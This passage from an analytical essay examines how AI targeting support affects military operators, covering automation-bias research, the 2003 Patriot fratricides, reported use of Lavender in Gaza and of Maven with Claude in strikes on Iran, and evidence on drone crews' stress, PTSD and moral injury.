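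Both teams scored higher with the software, but the team whose members knew each other less well improved more. Its score rose from −0.70 to 0.00, and the other team's from −0.27 to −0.07. Mullins and Fiore suggest that the software made up for the less familiar team's disadvantage. With only two teams, however, any other difference between them could also explain the result.

Drivers and gunners benefited about equally, while commanders gained much less. Mullins and Fiore think this is because commanders still had to evaluate each suggestion before passing it on. That fits the shift from searching to checking well, but the experiment had only four commanders.

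A higher combined score does not necessarily mean that people found the work easier, because the score can also rise when the team gets faster, and the paper does not report the two separately. Mullins and Fiore consider a higher workload acceptable if performance improves enough, which is reasonable for a short mission but less so for months of shifts. Finishing quickly is also a poor measure of whether soldiers shot at the right things. The gunners had software that highlighted enemy forces in all ten missions, so the experiment cannot show how that kind of help affected them.

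The US Air Force reported larger gains in speed from its DASH experiments (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), which began in 2025. In these trials, battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, worked with AI tools from several developers. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025) reported that machine support led to much faster and better decisions in the first trial. *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy* (Henley, 2025) reported recommendations in under ten seconds in the second trial, and 30 times as many options as teams without AI produced. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that by September 2025 the time to produce a workable plan had fallen from minutes or tens of minutes to tens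 of seconds.

Researchers from the Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing collected workload data in the second trial, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*. The Air Force announced that AI speeds up decisions while people stay at the centre of the process, but not whether those people found the work easier. The first trial began with a baseline run on existing tools, according to Executive Gov. If the same people then repeated similar tasks with AI, practice may account for part of the improvement.

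Having thirty times as many options also has drawbacks. If a team used to come up with 3 plans and the software offers 90, reading each for only ten seconds takes 15 minutes, far longer than the software took to write them. In practice people will look at the first few, so whoever designed the ranking has already made much of the choice. Wood and colleagues warn about such framing effects, in which the way a choice is presented changes what people choose.

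### When people stop checking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It leads to errors of omission, when people miss a problem because the machine did not report it, and errors of commission, when they follow a machine's wrong advice.

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, students performed a simulated flying task in which they had to watch several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced problems and recommended what to do. The researchers told this half that the aid was very reliable but not perfect, and that the gauges were always right.

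When the aid failed to announce a problem, students who relied on it noticed the problem 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without the aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it in about 65 per cent of cases, although the gauges showed that it was wrong. So *c*, the share of wrong proposals that people catch, was about 0.35.

In a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues, professional pilots made mistakes similar to those students had made in the laboratory. Every pilot who received a false engine fire message shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed no fire. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that had never appeared. Such false memories could mislead an investigation after a strike, because an operator may sincerely report a check that did not happen.

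Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and found automation bias in beginners and experts, and in individuals and teams. Training and instructions did not reliably prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention. Operators are therefore more likely to miss the software's errors when they are busy, which may also be when commanders most value its speed.

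Automation bias is common enough to plan for, but its size depends on the people, the task and the display, so the 65 per cent figure from 1999 may not hold for a targeting system. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were more prone to over-rely on it, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Scielzo and Lin's participants, as described above, followed bad recommendations less often than good ones.

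### The Patriot crews of 2003

Patriot is a US air defence system that can detect, classify and engage aircraft and missiles largely by itself. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March a battery hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both men on board. Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew accepted the classification. On 2 April another unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

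The British inquiry into the first incident found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, which limited the crew's wider air picture. In the second incident, according to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready in case they had to fire. But the system was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready, without anyone deliberately approving the shot.

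The US Army asked John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, to examine the role of human performance. In a longer analysis, *Patriot Wars* (2017), he blamed what he called undisciplined automation, in which designers had handed one function after another to the machine without asking whether people could do the job that remained. Tests before the war had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the Army had neither fixed the problem nor trained crews to deal with it. Crews learned to react quickly and trust the system.

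Hawley's diagnosis is persuasive because the job combined two extremes that people handle badly, which an Army general described as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic. To step in during that minute, a crew would have needed to understand well how the software classified aircraft and how it went wrong, which takes more expertise than following its instructions. Hawley argued that Army training had provided too little of that expertise.

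Automation bias only partly explains the Tornado incident. Without a working identification signal or a full air picture, even a sceptical crew might have found nothing that contradicted the software. The crew also believed a missile was coming towards them, so as far as they knew, waiting could have killed them. Questioning the software more would have helped only if they had also had another source of information and time to use it.

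### Twenty seconds per target

The Patriot crews were defending themselves and had little control over the pace, but an army working through a long list of targets has more. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine on Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Wood and colleagues describe it as a database that gives each person a risk score based on phone calls, messaging data, social media connections and changes of address.

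Abraham's account came from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the system had at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, and that a check of a sample had found it right about 90 per cent of the time. One officer described reviewing dozens of targets a day, spending about 20 seconds on each before approving it. This review served mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

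The Israeli military rejected this account in a statement to The Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules. Wood and colleagues report that Israel says a human must approve every lethal action. They note that public knowledge of Lavender comes mainly from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

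Both sides agree that a system brought together information on individuals and that a person approved each attack, but they disagree about what that approval involved. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule can require an independent examination while officers under pressure spend 20 seconds on it. The military did not say in its statement how long an examination took, and outsiders cannot check.

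If the officers' figures are right, about 100 of every 1,000 people marked were not militants. Checking only whether the target is a man would catch the women among them but miss nearly all of the misidentified men. Critics infer that such approval is no real control. The inference is strong if the 20 seconds were the only check, but a short final review would matter less if other analysts had already examined each target properly.

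The officer also seems to have had time for longer checks, depending on what else the job involved. The officer did "dozens" a day, and even sixty 20-second checks take only 20 minutes, which suggests that overwork alone does not explain why they were so short. According to Abraham's sources, superiors pressed for more targets and had approved wide use of the system after the sample check. When an organisation has already decided to trust the software, people may have time to check its output but little reason to do so.

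### The Iran campaign and the Washington hearing

In the Iran war, US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and prioritising targets, with Anthropic's AI model Claude as an additional layer. Brennan reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said AI had helped cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

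The number of strikes in a day cannot show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but many people can review targets at once. If every target received 30 minutes of careful review, the work would take 500 hours, and 21 people on duty at all times could finish it in a day. Planners may also have prepared many of the targets before the war.

On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. According to O'Connor, it killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Several media outlets have cited US officials who confirmed American involvement, and have blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published the findings of its own investigation.

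The Lemkin Institute's *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, War, and the New Dystopia* (2026) goes further than this evidence allows when it presents the deaths in Minab as an example of how AI has sped up mass killing. It may be right, but nobody has publicly shown what the software recommended or what the people who approved the strike saw. If outdated intelligence was the cause, the case for the strike could have looked entirely convincing on screen. A reviewer would have needed to know how old the information was, and more time with the same case might not have helped.

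On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a US congressional body, held a hearing on military AI and human rights. Its *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from human rights organisations, research institutes and a university ethics centre. None represented the Defense Department. The commission also placed Abraham's report on Lavender in the record.

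The Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She doubted that someone who supervises several AI systems can spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it does harm. In many situations, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

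The research on automation bias makes her concern plausible, but she was describing a risk and had not measured what happened in Iran. Feldstein, who also testified, told O'Connor that operators' time to review targets is "exceedingly small" but gave no figure. To settle the question, the Pentagon would have to publish how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected. Even then, a high approval rate would be as hard to interpret as the constant agreement in the German air force's planning test.

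A 2023 Pentagon directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Software that only draws up a list of targets is not a weapon, so people can rely on it heavily without breaking that rule. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that a House committee's defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning.

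### When faster support leaves more time for judgement

Supporters of AI targeting can accept most of these problems and still argue that people judge better when software does the searching. Even *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a critical report from the US advocacy group ARI, grants that the case for military AI is serious, since it can process more information, and faster, than any human team. People also make terrible mistakes without AI. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and O'Connor notes that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

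In the analyst's example, the argument could work if the headquarters took on 10 targets a shift instead of 21. The team would then have 42 minutes for each target. It would spend 5 minutes understanding the software's result and have 37 left for deciding and approving, compared with 15 before the software arrived. The team would attack more targets than before and still judge each one more carefully. But someone has to limit the number of targets, and a commander at war has strong reasons not to.

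Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, explains that in British targeting doctrine a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, while a policy adviser asks whether it should happen at all. A lawful strike may still anger a country whose help is needed to end the war. No fixed rule settles whether a strike should happen, so AI software that speeds up the search for targets mainly helps if people use the saved time to think about that question. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements stay with people before they fully integrate the software.

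More time helps only if people can use it to find errors. To do that, they need to know where the information came from and how old it is, and preferably have a source that the software did not use. An article in Small Wars Journal argues that an operator who cannot explain why the software recommended a target cannot validate it, and calls for legal reviews to set realistic time standards for human assessment. In a letter to Congress in June 2026, ARI and its allies asked for enough time and information for "genuine judgment". Neither specifies how many minutes that would take, and a single number would probably be wrong, since assessing a tank in an open field takes less thought than assessing a house in a city.

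People also need a reason to look for errors. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues found that students made fewer automation errors when they knew they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Adding a second person to the crew did not help. This suggests that a second signature at a headquarters is a weak safeguard if both people rely on the same screen. It also suggests that superiors should question careless approvals as seriously as delays.

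Finally, people have to check whether the decisions were right. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing procedures can make the same mistakes faster. He considers checking the results afterwards more important than whether a human or a machine decided. One such check, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), examined early AI-supported US targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced harm to civilians.

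## Emotional strain during and after a mission

An operator with enough time to check a target may still be too frightened to check it well, and one who checks it properly may still relive the strike at night months later. Researchers have studied how fear affects decisions mostly in laboratories, and the lasting emotional harm mostly with questionnaires. They have hardly studied either in crews who use AI.

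### Deciding under acute stress

When people feel threatened, their bodies release adrenaline within seconds and cortisol over the following minutes. Their attention narrows to whatever seems most urgent. In a 1971 experiment, Gershon Weltman and two colleagues put people in a pressure chamber and let them believe it was simulating a dive to 60 feet, although the pressure never changed. These people did as well as a comparison group on a task in the centre of their view but noticed fewer lights at the edge.

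An operator under similar stress might judge a highlighted vehicle as well as usual but miss the person walking towards it. Narrow attention can help if the software has highlighted the right thing, but it does harm when the important information is elsewhere on the screen.

Stress also makes people more likely to repeat what worked before without considering whether it still makes sense. In a 2009 experiment by the psychologists Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf, some participants first had to hold a hand in ice-cold water while a stranger watched. Everyone then learned two actions that each earned a different food, and ate one of the foods until they no longer wanted it. Unstressed participants then chose the action for that food less often, while stressed participants carried on as before. Similarly, a stressed operator who has just approved twenty correct recommendations might approve the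 next one out of habit, though findings about food choices may not carry over to air strikes.

In a more realistic study from 2012, Arne Nieuwenhuys and two colleagues had 36 police officers respond to suspects who suddenly appeared on a video screen and either fired a gun or surrendered. In half of the test, a small cannon could shoot plastic bullets back at the officers. With the cannon switched on, the officers' eye movements hardly changed, but they shot more of the suspects who were surrendering. They seem to have acted on what they expected to see. A display that guides the operator's eyes to the right spot may therefore not be enough to prevent such mistakes.

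In 1988, crew members on the USS Vincennes reported that an approaching aircraft was descending, while the ship's own recordings showed that the aircraft, an airliner, was climbing. The US Navy's investigation suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led people to distort the data without realising it. However, nobody had measured the crew's stress, so this explanation was inferred afterwards.

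It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to military crews, because no ethics committee would let researchers frighten people as badly as an incoming missile does. People also respond to stress differently. Tom Smeets and his colleagues found in 2019 that stress led to more habitual behaviour only in participants whose cortisol rose strongly. Grant Shields and two colleagues combined the results of many experiments in 2016 and found that stress impaired working memory and flexible thinking, but had mixed effects on people's ability to hold back a response. Habits can also be useful, since a crew that has practised stopping at the words "cease fire" will probably also stop when frightened.

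Very few experiments have studied drone crews. *Stress among UAV operators* (2014) reported that a search of the psychological literature found only one published experiment on stress in drone pilots. Crews who fly from a base at home aren't under fire, but they have reason to fear for soldiers on the ground, who may die if the crew hesitates. Fear for others might narrow attention just as much as fear for oneself, but the experiments described here didn't test that.

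### Post-traumatic stress, burnout and moral injury

People often call any lasting distress after military service "trauma", but it can have quite different causes:

| | Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | Burnout | Moral injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical cause | Facing or witnessing death or serious injury | Months of too much work and too little rest | Doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs |
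| Typical symptoms | Unwanted memories, avoidance of reminders, being constantly on edge | Exhaustion, cynicism about the work, a sense of achieving little | Guilt, shame, anger, loss of trust in oneself or in superiors |
| Status | Psychiatric diagnosis, if symptoms last more than a month | A work-related problem, according to the World Health Organization, and not a disease | No diagnosis of its own, and no agreed definition |

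Suppose an operator launches a missile at a lawful target, and a child then runs into view and dies in the explosion. If the operator has unwanted memories of the death for months and avoids everything that recalls it, this suggests PTSD. If he has no flashbacks but can no longer believe that he is a decent person, his condition is closer to moral injury. An operator who has worked night shifts for two years may feel nothing about the child and only want the shift to end, which sounds more like burnout. One person can suffer from all three at once, but the distinction matters because more rest may help with burnout but will not settle whether the operator did something wrong.

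*Application of unmanned aerial vehicles in modern battlefields* (Xue, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a review from Chinese military hospitals, argues that trauma in drone crews is mainly moral. It says that drone operators often do not meet the formal definition of PTSD because nobody threatens their lives. This goes too far, because the current American diagnostic manual also counts repeated exposure to disturbing details on a screen if it is part of a person's job. The review also contradicts itself about social isolation, which one table lists as protecting drone crews and the text rightly describes as a risk.

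Psychologists have developed questionnaires for moral injury, but the main surveys of drone crews measured PTSD symptoms and general distress. The survey results therefore provide little information about how many crew members feel guilty over a strike without having those symptoms.

### Far from the battlefield and close to the target

People who sit thousands of kilometres from a war can still suffer from it. In *Why moral injury could be a signature wound of the AI battlefield* (Campbell, 2026), Jesse Kirkpatrick, who studies military ethics at George Mason University, explains this as a "paradox of distance". He imagines an operator who sees a man plant a bomb in the morning, buy milk in the afternoon and teach his children football in the evening. If the operator later takes part in killing him, the act is in one sense more personal than firing at a stranger across a field. *The contribution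 of personal and seniority variables*, a study of Israeli drone operators, similarly describes them as physically far from combat but psychologically on the battlefield.

The US Air Force psychologist Wayne Chappelle and his colleagues have produced much of the data on drone crews. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) compares two surveys of people who operated armed Predator and Reaper drones from bases in the United States. The first, done on paper in 2010, had 670 respondents, and the second, done online in 2012, had 1,094. The share with high general distress fell from about 20 per cent to 11 per cent, and the share with high PTSD scores fell from 5 per cent to 1.6 per cent.

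Between the surveys, the Air Force placed psychologists with top-secret clearances in some units so that crews could talk to them about classified missions, and several units made their shifts more predictable. These changes may have helped, but the switch from paper to an online form could also explain part of the drop. Chappelle and colleagues advise caution in comparing the two years.

Chappelle, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *An analysis of post-traumatic stress symptoms*, gave a higher figure of 4.3 per cent, from 1,084 crew members. The two papers almost certainly used the same online survey, because both had a response rate of 49 per cent and both found 17 people with high scores. Their figures differ because they applied different criteria to the questionnaire, which asks people to rate from 1 to 5 how much each of 17 symptoms has bothered them in the past month. The 1.6 per cent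 are the people who scored at least 50 points out of 85. The 4.3 per cent are the 47 people who rated one symptom of reliving the event, three of avoidance and two of being on edge as at least moderate, and 30 of them scored below 50. Neither figure is a rate of diagnosed PTSD, which would have required interviews with clinicians.

About half of the crews did not answer, and they may have been healthier or sicker than those who did. If none of those who did not answer had the symptoms, the overall rate would be about 2.1 per cent. If they had the symptoms twice as often as those who answered, it would be about 6.5 per cent. Both figures are below the 10 to 18 per cent that the paper gives for military personnel returning from deployment.

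According to Psychiatric News' *Pilots Show Similar Mental Health Outcomes* (2013), Jean Otto and Bryant Webber used medical records to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft who had served in the US Air Force between 2003 and 2011. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, they found similar rates of 12 mental health outcomes. This contradicts both the idea that flying drones is much worse for pilots' mental health than flying crewed aircraft and the idea that distance protects them.

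Checking crews only for PTSD can miss much of their emotional strain. *Occupational stress in Remotely Piloted Aircraft System operators*, a survey of UK drone crews, found no probable cases of PTSD. But 30 per cent had milder PTSD symptoms that were likely to affect their work, 20 per cent had moderate symptoms of depression, and 70 per cent reported that psychological symptoms significantly impaired their functioning. The survey also found potentially hazardous drinking in 41 per cent. The crews were at no greater risk of mental health problems than other groups in the British forces, so some of these problems may come from military life in general.

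According to Army Times' *DOD ordered to study mental health impacts among military drone pilots* (2026), a 2023 review concluded that drone crews generally have more psychiatric symptoms than crews who fly aboard their aircraft. This seems to contradict Otto and Webber, but they counted diagnoses, and only among pilots. People can have many symptoms without seeing a doctor, and drone crews also include sensor operators and intelligence coordinators.

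### Why long hours and night shifts matter so much

Crews surveyed by Chappelle and colleagues in 2012 named understaffing, long hours, rotating shifts and extra administrative work as their main sources of stress. Combat was not among the top stressors. People who worked more than 50 hours a week were about twice as likely to report high distress as people who worked less. The risk was similarly high for shift workers and people who had done the job for more than two years. The British crews also mentioned work timing and shift patterns most often.

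Poor sleep is probably part of the explanation. Many American crews switched between day, evening and night shifts every 30 or 60 days. Even among those who did not meet the symptom criteria for PTSD, 32 per cent had at least moderate trouble sleeping, compared with 89 per cent of those who did. People who sleep badly get frustrated more easily and concentrate less well, so a disturbing strike may be harder to cope with after a month of night shifts.

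Shifts can also isolate people. Deployed soldiers live with others who went through the same events, but a drone operator goes home after a strike to a family who may be asleep and are not allowed to hear about it. In the 2010 survey, crews named this daily change between war and home as one of their main stressors. Of those with PTSD symptoms in 2012, 91 per cent felt distant or cut off from other people, although the disorder can cause this feeling as well as result from it.

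Long hours may also predict distress because people who work more hours are exposed to more combat. The 2012 survey could not separate the effect of this exposure from that of the hours themselves, because it did not record which events people had witnessed. The link it found between hours and PTSD symptoms was also fairly weak. Crews with long weeks were 2.4 times as likely to have the symptoms, but this fell to about 1.7 times when the analysis accounted for age, rank, shifts and other factors, a result compatible with no effect.

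*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a later study by Chappelle's group, surveyed 715 crew members about traumatic events. All had witnessed at least one in real time, and 6.15 per cent met the symptom criteria. The odds were higher for those who worked more than 50 hours a week, and rose with the number of times they had seen enemy forces kill bystanders or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death. Whether anyone had anticipated the risk to the bystanders made no difference.

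Killing may therefore disturb crews more than the earlier list of stressors suggests. Crews have to put up with a bad roster every week, while a disturbing strike may happen once a year, so they will tend to complain about the roster when asked about their main sources of stress at work. Chappelle and colleagues also cite a study of more than 2,700 US soldiers that linked killing, and feeling responsible for it, to PTSD symptoms. Meeting Koch's demand that crews be able to live with their missions thus requires attention to both the shift plan and what crews see on camera.

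### What crews do not report

The anonymous survey found PTSD symptoms in 4.3 per cent of crew members, but the medical records in Otto and Webber's study contained a PTSD diagnosis for fewer than 1 per cent. Some of this gap is expected, because symptoms on a questionnaire are not a diagnosis and the records covered only pilots. But crews also have good reasons to avoid doctors. A US Air Force pilot who receives a psychiatric diagnosis loses permission to fly until treatment has succeeded and the Air Force has granted a waiver, and even then may have to wait three months to a year. Crew members may also worry about their security clearance or their next promotion.

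Air Force medical records up to 2019 fit this explanation. Compared with people in other Air Force jobs, drone pilots had less than half the rate of mental health and behavioural diagnoses, but a 32 per cent higher rate of sleep disorders. A pilot may find it easier to tell a doctor about bad sleep than about nightmares of a strike. Other drone crew members had a 32 per cent higher rate of PTSD diagnoses than people in other jobs.

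These figures cannot prove that pilots hide their problems. The Air Force selects pilots more strictly than it selects most of its staff, so they may really be healthier, and night shifts alone could explain the bad sleep. Anonymous surveys should reduce the fear of consequences, but the crews' own commanders emailed the invitation, and people could answer at their workstations. Chappelle and colleagues think some respondents may therefore have played down their symptoms. If so, the true rate is higher than 4.3 per cent, but nobody knows by how much.

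### Ukrainian crews under fire

Almost all these studies are about people who worked in safety. In Ukraine, operators of first-person-view (FPV) drones work near the front, where enemy drone crews hunt for them. They steer these small aircraft through video goggles, often directly into the target. They may see a person's face just before the drone explodes and then have to hide from an attack. They therefore face both the danger that usually causes PTSD in soldiers and the close view of killing that troubles remote crews.

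No representative study of these crews' mental health exists, according to *Синдром розірваного неба* ("The syndrome of the torn sky"), an August 2026 ZN.ua article by the Ukrainian lawyer and reserve officer Valentyn Kovalskyi. He describes soldiers who constantly expect a strike from above and may still be triggered by the sound of a motor after the war. He also writes that drone operators have the least physical contact with the enemy of any soldiers but the closest view of deaths, which they watch live. His account is plausible and he has military training, but he doesn't report how common these reactions are.

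The available numbers are for Ukrainian soldiers in general. Xue and colleagues cite a study in which 21.5 per cent of combat-exposed Ukrainian personnel had complex PTSD, a form that also includes trouble controlling emotions, a lasting negative self-image and relationship difficulties. This figure shouldn't be applied to drone crews, who may be better protected than infantry in some places and a preferred target in others. Many soldiers also had very little preparation. *Psychological resilience in trench warfare* reports that Ukraine mobilised half a million civilians without combat experience early in the full-scale invasion.

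The American results are just as hard to transfer. The people in those studies drove home after work, and they complained mainly about rosters and night shifts. A better roster might still help a crew in a cellar near the front, but it will not remove the danger. The lack of data on these crews is serious because they have the most experience of the kind of drone warfare that other armed forces are now preparing for.

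### Responsibility for an error nobody could see

AI could add to the strain by making people answer for mistakes they had no chance of noticing. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 may have been in this position, since it had little information that contradicted the software. Devitt (2022) calls such people "cooked apples", meaning good soldiers whose institution has put them in a situation where they can hardly act well, as opposed to "bad apples", who commit crimes on purpose. They also risk becoming what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls "moral crumple zones", absorbing the blame for a failure of the whole system as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

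In Devitt's view, people deserve moral blame only if they knew the situation, could intervene and were free to decide. An operator who could not have detected the error does not meet the first condition. But people can feel guilty even when they do not meet these conditions. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own and still feels a regret that no bystander would feel. An essay from the organisation AI and Faith describes a similar experience in military settings, using the navy chaplain Jonathan Alexander's term "moral enmeshment", which means feeling deeply responsible for outcomes one cannot directly control.

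Train drivers provide some evidence that blameless people can suffer badly. In a study published in 1992, about one in six London Underground drivers had PTSD a month after someone had gone under their train, which the drivers usually could not have prevented. This rate is not a reliable guide to how many operators far from the target would develop PTSD after an AI error, because the drivers were present when it happened.

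### Acting on advice one does not understand

If a strike goes wrong, an operator who approved a finished case without doing the search may struggle to explain, even privately, why it seemed right. *How AI Learns the Bundeswehr's "Innere Führung"* (Hofstetter and Verbovszky, 2023) draws on interviews with ten officers of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, about AI and their code of leadership. The officers cared a great deal about such explanations. One said that mistakes happen wherever people work, and that a soldier has to stand by them, as long as he can give the reasons for his decision and conclude that he can answer for it.

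An operator who acted on a recommendation without understanding it can honestly say only that the system rated the target highly. That may satisfy an inquiry if the system was usually right, but it is a poor justification to give oneself. Another officer said that even if an AI's decision had led to fewer deaths, the families of dead soldiers would have nobody to talk to about it. He wondered whether that might be worse than consequences people can work through afterwards.

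All ten officers supported the use of AI and agreed that the military leader who uses it is responsible for it. Their conditions were realistic training with the system, proof of how often it fails, and the freedom to decide for themselves whether to use it. The last condition is the hardest to meet in an armed force that has built its procedures around the software.

Hofstetter and Verbovszky acknowledge that ten people cannot represent the Bundeswehr. Hofstetter was also working on a military AI project herself, and the guiding question for the interviews was based on the assumption that soldiers would use AI willingly. The agreement among the officers is therefore weak evidence of what soldiers in general think. The interviews are more useful for the worries that the officers raised despite that assumption.

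### Waiting for the effect

One of these worries was the delay between releasing a system and seeing what it does. An officer may send out an autonomous weapon at 10:00 that attacks at 10:40, when a bus may have stopped beside the target. The officer made the decision, but it can look and feel as if the machine had made it. One interviewee said that tank soldiers dislike this kind of distance and prefer to look out of the hatch and decide for themselves, even though they know how dangerous that is.

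Another officer saw little new in it, since a commander in a tent ten kilometres behind the front also orders troops to take a position and remains responsible if they attack the village next to it. The comparison is fair regarding responsibility, but those troops can see the village and refuse, or call back to ask, whereas a commander who releases a weapon has to foresee such cases or rely on the software to recognise them.

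Research on dread fits the unease better than Hofstetter and Verbovszky's explanation, which is delay discounting, the tendency to prefer sooner rewards over later ones. If people simply discounted the future, a harm forty minutes away should trouble them less than an immediate one. In a 2006 study of dread, Gregory Berns and his colleagues let people choose between electric shocks of different strengths and delays, and some preferred a stronger shock now to a weaker one later because they hated the wait. They were waiting for their own pain, however, and nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with harm to others.

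The strain of the wait probably also depends on whether the officer can still recall the weapon. A recall function would reduce the officer's helplessness but add to the work, because the officer would have to keep looking out for the bus throughout the forty minutes, which is another long watch for a rare and terrible event. Without one, the officer might see the bus arrive and be unable to do anything.

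### What the chaplains are preparing for

All three burdens are predicted, but nobody has yet published measurements that compare moral injury in crews with and without AI support. Kirkpatrick told Campbell that whether AI increases moral injury at all remains an open question. He can imagine that it would if people have "nominal responsibility without genuine control". AI could also reduce moral injury. Software that analyses the video would spare analysts many hours of violent footage, and if it prevented mistaken strikes, fewer people would have to live with one.

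In early September 2026, some of the chaplains in US Army Europe and Africa attended a small conference on the moral and spiritual effects of missions that involve AI. According to Campbell, the training covered the sense of detachment that can come with flying FPV drones, and automated systems that leave soldiers less time to think about the moral consequences of what they do. An article in a U.S. Army magazine proposes that chaplains also serve as AI ethicists, who would assess systems and help bring ethics into their design. This would involve chaplains before a mission as well as after it, though most would need technical training to judge a targeting system.

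The other services have similar concerns. Travis Air Force Base's *Moral injury symposium educates Air Force religious affairs teams* (2026) describes a January event where Air Force chaplains and leaders learned to recognise moral injury. In November, Clarke's *Archbishop Broglio warns U.S. soldiers are increasingly at risk of ‘moral injury’* (2026) reported that the Catholic archbishop for the US military was increasingly concerned about operators who manage killing from a physical and moral distance. Such concern deserves attention because chaplains and bishops hear things that soldiers would never write on a questionnaire, but it cannot show how common moral injury is or whether it is increasing.

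There is also little evidence on how much chaplains can do about moral injury. The AI and Faith essay refers to research in which veterans from units with embedded chaplains had significantly lower rates of it. But those units may have differed from others in other ways, such as their missions or leadership, which could explain the lower rates.

Better data may come from a study that the US Congress has ordered. DefenseScoop's *Annual defense policy bill calls for psychological study on drone operators, analysts* (2025) reports that the Pentagon will study how common PTSD, depression, anxiety, burnout and moral injury are among drone operators and analysts. Including analysts is sensible because AI often changes their work the most. To learn how AI affects these conditions, though, the researchers would also have to record which software each person used, how many of its recommendations they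 approved, and whether they later found out that one was wrong.

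## Whether weapons systems should make killing emotionally easier

A weapons system can spare its operators distress by helping them avoid strikes they would later regret, or by making them feel less about the strikes they carry out. If designers of a targeting display replaced the magnified image of each vehicle with a grey square, renamed the "strike" button "confirm" and made the camera switch off before impact, operators might sleep better. But they might also lose the unease that makes people check an image again, and they would find the mission bearable partly because they were less aware of what they were doing.

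Koch's demand that people be emotionally able to master each situation does not rule out a display that leaves operators feeling nothing, since they would have no feelings to master. Whether such a display is acceptable depends on what the feelings it removes would have done. They may prevent wrongful killing, cause it, or only harm the people who have them.

### The case for lowering the burden

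Fear and anger can make soldiers cruel. In a 2006 US Army survey of troops in Iraq, fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all civilians as insurgents. Those who were stressed, angry, anxious or mourning a comrade were more likely to say they had mistreated civilians. The survey can't prove that these feelings caused the mistreatment, because the hardest fighting may have produced both. Still, the roboticist Ronald Arkin sees an advantage in machines that have no emotions to cloud their judgement, and a similar argument supports keeping human operators calm.

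Soldiers may also hesitate because they fear legal consequences rather than out of conscience. One officer told Hofstetter and Verbovszky that on deployment nobody really wanted to shoot, because everyone feared a prosecutor would come after them. Reducing that fear would not make anyone less compassionate, though it might make some people less careful.

Soldiers' own welfare matters too. Devitt assumes that armed forces should reduce the conditions that cause moral injury. She admits this is controversial, because absolute pacifists think killing is always wrong and expect soldiers to suffer for it. But if some wars are just, it is hard to see why a soldier who acted rightly should suffer years of guilt. Massimiliano Cappuccio and his colleagues go further and argue that autonomous weapons could relieve soldiers of the burden of killing even if the AI cannot solve complex ethical puzzles.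 By that argument alone, the relief is a gain even if the machine attacks the wrong people.

Another of the German officers made a better argument. He considered it very important that software can help people make fewer of the mistakes that would burden them for life, and so keep a clean conscience. Devitt describes four uses of AI that could do this, which Larry Lewis identified from more than 2,000 incidents of civilian harm:

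- warning the crew that people have moved into the target area;
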